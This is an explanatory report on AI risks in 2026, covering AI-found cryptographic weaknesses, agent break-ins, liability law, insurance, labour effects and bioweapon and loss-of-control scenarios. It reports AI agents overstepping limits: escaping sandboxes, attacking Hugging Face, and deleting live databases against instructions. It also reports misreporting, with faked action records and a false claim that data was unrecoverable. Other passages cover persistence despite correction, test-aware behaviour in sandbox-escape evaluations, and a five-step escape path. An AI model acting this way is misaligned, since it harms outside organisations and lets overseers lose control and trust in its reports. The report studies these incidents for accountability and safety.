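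In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found such a shortcut in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was not yet in general use. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that the model worked largely by itself for about 60 hours to find the weakness. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. For HAWK's smallest test version, the weakness cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

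In late November, rumours spread that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that Anthropic then announced a much narrower result. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical weakness in some of the mathematics behind newer, "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that a group of 21 leading cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking the new standards. Experts in Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* also agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

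On 2 December, the US government published two statements that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies, along with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said jointly that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, explained that the statements were about different questions. Current encryption still works, but spies are already copying encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

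The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this danger. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to upgrade its encryption, and z the years until someone can break its current encryption. If x + y > z, some of the data will become readable while it must still be secret. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years, needs 5 years to upgrade, and has 15 years before its current encryption fails. Since 20 + 5 is more than 15, the hospital is already sending records that a spy could copy now and decrypt while they must still be secret. AI makes z smaller and harder to estimate. The NSA wants organisations to reduce y, the only one of the three they can easily change.

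Nobody outside the government and the companies knows exactly what prompted the warnings. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA referred to discoveries by several companies, so it may not have meant only Anthropic's research. No harm from these discoveries is documented. But a practical way to break RSA would be dangerous even if the company that found it never released the model, because a spy or thief could steal the method. According to a report cited by The Standard, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

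### Who gains first, attackers or defenders

Once a model finds a flaw in a program, a criminal could exploit it or the program's developer could fix it. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in the software store. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the software, and helped test the fixes. Cryptographers dropped the HAWK scheme before anyone depended on it.

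Defenders have some advantages. A software company has its own source code, can search for flaws before it sells a product, and can protect every customer with one update. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the victim has not fixed. The outcome depends largely on timing, because a flaw remains dangerous from the day an attacker can find it until the victim installs the fix.

Suppose that software companies get a new model 60 days before criminals have one as good, and take 20 days to find and repair a flaw. A bank that installs the update within 10 days is protected at least 30 days before criminals have such a model. A small hospital that takes 180 days is exposed for 140 days. A longer head start would help the hospital, and so would having an engineer to install the update sooner. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April with this kind of head start in mind.

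Organisations with little money are therefore likely to suffer first. In the encryption case, a security executive quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* warned that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to upgrade quickly enough. In their August letter, the companies asked technology firms to make AI defences available to operators of critical infrastructure, and governments to provide more funding, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026).

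Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' filters could not distinguish its security team from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. Such programmes could help defenders more than attackers if the developer can verify who the defenders are before an emergency. Open-weight models require no such check, but they are equally available to criminals.

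### Security lapses or a sign of how capable agents behave

Critics in the industry blame many of the 2026 incidents on poor security at the companies, according to the Associated Press. Much evidence supports them. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials and restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Irregular left a test connected to the internet, and AISI did not tell its agents what was off limits. Google's model got into one company by guessing passwords, which depended as much on that company's weak security as on the model. On this view, the remedy is the well-known practice of isolating tests, watching them closely and stopping them when something goes wrong.

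Poor security let the agents get out, but it does not explain why they then attacked someone. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from its attack, even after the model learned that it was dealing with real software developers.

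Agents can cause this kind of harm without malice. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says that training had rewarded the behaviour, because agents sometimes earned the reward for a task by breaking into another part of the system when the intended tools did not work. Its review found that such behaviour increased during one of the research model's training runs. Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. These tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

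The two explanations are compatible, since training produced agents that would go beyond their instructions to finish a task, and poor security let them reach real victims. If developers fixed only the security, they would need every sandbox to hold against models that are getting better at escaping. Changing the training might reduce the problem at its source, and Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions. OpenAI's result with its commercial product also suggests that instructions can change this behaviour a great deal. But Mythos 5 persisted despite correction, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

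To help separate the two causes, a developer could put the same model in a fully simulated internet, forbid it to touch certain systems, and give it tasks it can complete only by disobeying. If it obeyed, unclear instructions would be a better explanation for the real incidents; if it disobeyed, the developer would have to change the model. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with the company.

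## What economic damage can follow, and who pays for it?

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers after OpenAI's agents broke into them during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. A failure like this destroys value and benefits nobody. A system that works well can also cost people money, for example when an insurer uses it to answer customers' questions and hires fewer call-centre staff, but the insurer saves on wages and its customers may pay less.

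### Losses from systems that fail

A coding agent that can edit a company's database can often delete it too. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. In response, Replit separated the databases its agents use for testing from those that hold real data.

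In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent running Claude had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had found a digital key in an unrelated file, and the hosting company's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. The hosting company later recovered the data.

Large companies have had similar trouble. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said the outage affected a single service in part of China. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but few engineers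 would delete a working system to fix a fault in it. A company that gives an agent an employee's permissions is relying on judgement the agent may not have.

Other failures mainly waste outsiders' time. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications on US government forms and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that neither had much effect because the applications were incomplete and the tip ended up as spam.

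Most payments on public record have been small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of a A$440,000 fee to the Australian government for a report containing AI-generated errors. In both cases the company that used the system paid, not the model's developer.

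A 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY gives a much larger figure. Of 975 senior executives, 99% said their companies had lost money to AI-related risks, and EY put the average loss at $4.4 million. However, the survey counted problems such as regulatory breaches and biased outputs, and its figures depend on executives' own estimates. EY also sells advice on managing these risks. Nobody has a reliable total for the cost of AI failures, partly because companies that lose data have little reason to publicise it.

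### Lost jobs and the dispute over young workers

Employers replace workers with an AI system when it does part of their work well enough for less money. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where a language model could do the largest share of the work.

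Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in them in June 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, or 19% fewer. This 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs, and it came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people, and it had widened from 15% a year earlier.

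Several economists doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work is the cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment, and that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), this may be because remote work makes junior staff more costly to train.

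The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America, a research group, adds that graduates' position in the job market had been weakening for years before generative AI spread, and that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023.

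These are good reasons to doubt that AI started the decline. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI has contributed since, because the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after the move to remote work. Rising unemployment among all young people also doesn't rule out an extra effect in exposed occupations. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found that employers in the United States and Britain began hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so this finding partly supports Deming.

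Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists after they allow for remote work but shrinks when they allow for education. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. AI may well explain some of the recent widening, but how much is unknown. Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not are hard to interpret, because a growing firm may be more likely both to adopt AI and to hire, and a firm that expects to adopt it may stop hiring beforehand.

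Even if AI is the cause, safety testing would not have protected these young workers, because the systems that replaced them were doing the job properly. Better testing might even speed up job losses, because employers give more work to systems they trust. A later release would give people more time to adjust, but they would also need policies such as unemployment insurance or retraining. Courts generally don't make companies compensate workers for replacing them with a cheaper way to do the work.

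### When many companies depend on one model

If one bank's payment system stops working for a day, its customers may be able to use another bank. They lose that option if every bank relies on the same AI model and it fails. Suppose ten banks each run their payments with an AI model that fails on 1% of days. The table compares ten separate models, which fail independently, with one model that all ten banks share.

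| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bank outages a year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days a year with at least one bank out | About 35 | 3.65 |
| Days with three or more banks out | One in about 24 years | 3.65 a year |
| Chance that all ten are out on a given day | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

When banks share a model, the average number of outages stays the same and days without any outages become more common. But the outages all happen at the same time, which is more expensive if customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose the damage on any day is $1 million multiplied by the square of the number of banks that are out, so that one outage costs $1 million and ten cost $100 million. The average cost is about $109,000 a day with separate models and $1 million a day with a shared one.

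On these assumptions, a shared model would be the better choice if it failed on fewer than about 0.11% of days. That may be achievable, since a developer with ten banks as customers can afford more testing than any of the banks could alone. A missed fault would also cost more because it could affect all ten banks, so a developer should test a widely used model more thoroughly than a niche one.

Buying from different developers gives less protection than the table suggests, because their models are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models tended to be more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

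Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it never breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take the applicant the algorithm ranked second. Its own recruiters would have assessed the remaining applicants independently and might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated.

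Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would make better hires on average if both kept their recruiters. As with the AI developers in the race model, choices that are sensible for each firm can leave them all worse off. Applicants can suffer too, because anyone the shared algorithm wrongly rejects has no second employer to try.

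### The CrowdStrike outage and the work of financial supervisors

A failure of ordinary software in 2024 gives some idea of the damage a shared fault can do. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July it sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

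The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, apart from Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the whole year. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of those losses. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its own loss at around $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars.

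CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong, but users of a model that gives bad advice on loans might not notice for months because the model keeps running. Developers could limit the damage by sending each update to a small share of customers first, as CrowdStrike has done since its outage, though this works best for faults that appear quickly.

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned about the financial sector's dependence on a few AI suppliers and about the risk that firms' models will lead them to trade in the same way. If many funds' models respond to bad news by selling, prices fall further, which may prompt the models to sell again, even if none of them is malfunctioning. The same month, a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the financial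 firms that responded were already using AI. When the firms named their outside suppliers of models, three companies made up 44% of the answers.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. The following month, EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, which brought them under direct oversight. The list included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run many AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

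In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's authorities for waiting to see what would happen and urged them to run stress tests based on AI failures. For example, a supervisor could ask every bank what it would do if its main model were unavailable for a week, and might discover that most planned to switch to the same substitute. A financial crisis caused by a shared AI model has been predicted, but none has been documented.

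### Why developers may underspend on safety

CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its mistake. An AI developer that expects others to bear most of the cost of its mistakes will spend too little on preventing them. In the earlier example, a month of testing costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss, which prevents an average loss of $50 million. If the developer would have to pay only a fifth of any loss, the testing saves it an average of only $10 million, half of what the testing costs. The rest of the loss is an externality, and liability law is one way to make the developer take it into account.

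Developers' contracts often limit how much they owe customers. OpenAI's terms for individual users have limited its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. People who have no contract with the developer can sue for negligence, but they must show that it took too little care, which is hard when the developer has all the logs. American courts also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. A shop that loses a day's sales because its bank's AI model failed would probably recover nothing from the developer.

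Under strict liability, the injured person would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Kahn compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner must compensate anyone it hurts, however careful the owner was. The idea gained support during the incidents of 2026. It suits AI in one important respect, because courts would not have to decide how much testing is enough, which has no agreed answer. The developer would decide that for itself, knowing that it would pay for its mistakes.

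Kahn lists three drawbacks: strict liability might not work, might hold back open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability might not work because a victim would still have to trace the harm to the model, and a developer can't pay more than it and its insurers have. If they could pay only $1 billion, a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss would cost them $10 million on average, and the month of testing would again look like a waste of money. The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but a small one could go bankrupt after a single serious incident.

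Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed to liability. They earn little or nothing from each copy, cannot see how people use it and cannot switch it off. Some might stop publishing their models, which would deprive researchers and defenders as well as criminals. A developer that is liable for every mistake a law firm makes with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself, because it could then control how the model is used and keep the profits that compensate for the risk. More of the economy would then depend on a few developers, making correlated failures more likely.

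American courts may soon have to consider how strict liability applies to chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 on grounds that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has adopted a form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Courts can order the producer to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A producer can also be liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, which matters for models that developers change after release.

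The directive will help with only some economic losses. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for the loss of data they use professionally. PocketOS could not have used it, because it is a company and the data belonged to its business. Hugging Face could not have used it either, because it is also a company and its main attacker was a model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

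The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which partly addresses the objection about open models. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurance can pay victims when a developer cannot, and insurers can charge careless companies more. But correlated failures make AI hard to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It pays out $100 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If all the customers use one model and any fault hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

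An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a fault in an AI system. The newspaper reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026.

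A business whose insurance policy excludes AI failures must pay for them itself, and if it cannot, the people it has harmed are not compensated. Some insurers sell separate cover for these failures. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. A specialist insurer can examine a model before setting a price, which gives developers a financial reason to test it. However, the insurer has few past claims to guide it, and a record of small losses is of little use in predicting a large one.

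### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco over how OpenAI develops and tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who rely on connected computers "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Economists make the same argument about externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people outside it.

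The suit makes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant oversight while it broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Public nuisance covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

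The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the list of incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical case was an attack on a stranger's server or an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have.

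California alleges that OpenAI has withheld the information that would settle this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint as saying that subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said in its published account that an alert on its own network led to the discovery.

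### What California wants and how OpenAI replies

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up related profits, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The size of the penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion. If it counted a misleading promise once for each of a million customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. None of these payments would directly compensate Hugging Face for its repairs.

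California has used public nuisance law before to make companies pay for a hazard. In 2019, three lead paint manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million to end a long case brought by the state's cities and counties. In OpenAI's case, the alleged hazard is the company's own continuing conduct, so changes to its testing might matter more than money.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies have found. He told the Associated Press that since the break-in OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several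 times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state points to the agent that entered an Australian government health portal in June.

Other developers' agents have also broken into real organisations, so it is fair to question why OpenAI is the defendant. But this does not show that OpenAI took enough care, since a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's better defence may be that nobody could have expected an attack on this scale. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but Hugging Face's own chief executive told CBS News that it felt "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around their restrictions weeks earlier, so a further escape was foreseeable. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would then cooperate to attack another company.

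OpenAI and California also disagree about who should pay for protection. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki compared AI safety to road safety. They argued that society made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. Outsiders would have to do part of this work for AI. Hospitals and banks, for example, will need better defences whatever OpenAI does, because criminals have AI too. But governments also required car makers to fit seat belts, and most require drivers to insure against harm to others, so the comparison supports rules for developers as well as spending by everyone else.

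No court has ruled on either claim. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could leave much of that evidence private. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to keep its records of the break-in.

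## Could a release end in catastrophe?

"Catastrophe" here means anything from an epidemic that kills 100,000 people to human extinction. A court can order a company to pay for rebuilt servers, but no company could compensate the victims of a man-made pandemic. AI has not caused anything on that scale, so the evidence consists of experiments, much smaller incidents and forecasts.

Researchers worry most that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, or that AI systems will escape human control. Either outcome would require several steps to succeed in turn. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, a modest improvement for any one step, the total rises to about 8%. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success at one step to 6% brings the total below 1%, assuming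 that the attacker has only one try and cannot find a way around the blocked step.

### From a chatbot to a biological weapon

| What an attacker must do | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Decide to cause mass harm | Deterrence, and monitoring that spots suspicious use |
| Learn how to make a dangerous agent | Leaving hazardous material out of training data, refusals, filters, checks on users |
| Get the materials | Suppliers' checks on orders, for example of synthetic DNA |
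| Do the laboratory work | Filters that block help with fixing failed experiments |
| Spread the agent faster than health services can respond | Disease surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment |

Some states and individuals may already intend to develop biological or chemical weapons. In a post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Legitimate research on a pathogen may look much the same, so these scientists may not have been working on weapons.

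Experts have become more worried about the knowledge a model can supply. In October 2025, an update to the international safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described the evidence as "limited and contested". By April 2026, a group called the International Dialogues on AI Safety was warning that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The largest public experiment on the question only weakly supports that warning.

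### The trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were switched off. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

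The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

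### Why later models could give a different result

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would probably have detected the effect of a model that turned most novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered.

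The models have also changed. GPT-5 came out about six weeks into the trial, and developers have released several generations since. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This suggests that poor manual skill was not the only obstacle, so newer models, which may not make the same errors, could help more.

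Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and get past the safety filters. And the participants were novices, so the result has little bearing on what a model could do for a trained scientist or a state. No comparable trial of a 2026 model had appeared by October.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their newer models

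Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met only CB-1, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

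In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with expert teams, and thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2.

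OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, on 30 October. The company rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, meaning roughly that it could help people with basic training create known threats. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's threshold for High in three of four tests, after the company adjusted for refusals. On one test of hazardous knowledge, it refused 9% of questions, compared with 29% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have the same weights, so refusals and account checks separate Astra's public users from Rosalind's abilities. This is why OpenAI offers Rosalind only to organisations it has approved.

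A High rating is partly a precaution. OpenAI gave the same rating to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence. It then gave that rating to GPT-5's reasoning model, which some of the novices in the trial could use. Nobody has documented a biological attack that succeeded because of AI. The companies estimate the danger from a model's on-screen answers, and the trial suggests that such answers can overstate what people can do in a lab.

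### Safeguards inside and outside the model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, though in early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Approved scientists can apply to use Mythos instead.

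These controls protect the public only until an attacker can download an equally good model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. It also points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

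RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends restricting access, screening ingredients, detecting misuse and preparing a response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Checks on DNA orders work whichever model an attacker used, and the United States has recently tightened its rules on them. A four-month delay before release helps mainly if governments and suppliers use it for measures like these.

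### How AI systems could escape human control

A loss of control would also need several steps:

1. Training produces a system that pursues aims its developer did not intend.
2. The system can carry out a long plan and overcome obstacles.
3. It gets past its containment and the people monitoring it.
4. It keeps running on computers that its developer cannot switch off.
5. It gains enough money, computing power or influence to do severe harm before anyone can stop it.

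The break-in at Hugging Face was a small, documented example of the first three steps, since OpenAI's agents exceeded their task, escaped their sandbox and faked some of their records. The break-in ended when Hugging Face cut the agents off. The last two steps remain forecasts, since Chan and colleagues write that "more capable systems might" form a network of agents that keeps running after its operators lose control of it.

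Developers can try to break this chain through training, containment or monitoring. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most tasks required escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These figures may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, and it may behave worse outside tests.

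The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists human marginalisation and extinction among the possible results of losing control, but notes that researchers had described the route to them only "in broad strokes". Losing control would not have to be catastrophic, just as computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Experts consulted for that edition rated a loss of control anywhere from implausible to likely. A year later, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities to cause one.

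### AI that speeds up AI research

Chan and colleagues explain how those capabilities might arrive quickly. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems amount to more and better researchers, who then build still better systems. Chan's co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. At r = 1.5, a doubling of research makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of research needs twice as much work, but they finish it in about 71% of the time the last one took. At r = 0.8, the next doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates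 between 1.2 and 1.9 from past AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

Other obstacles might well slow or prevent runaway growth. Researchers need chips for experiments, some kinds of data are scarce, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months. The economists' estimates of r are also based on limited data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the most extreme runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest.

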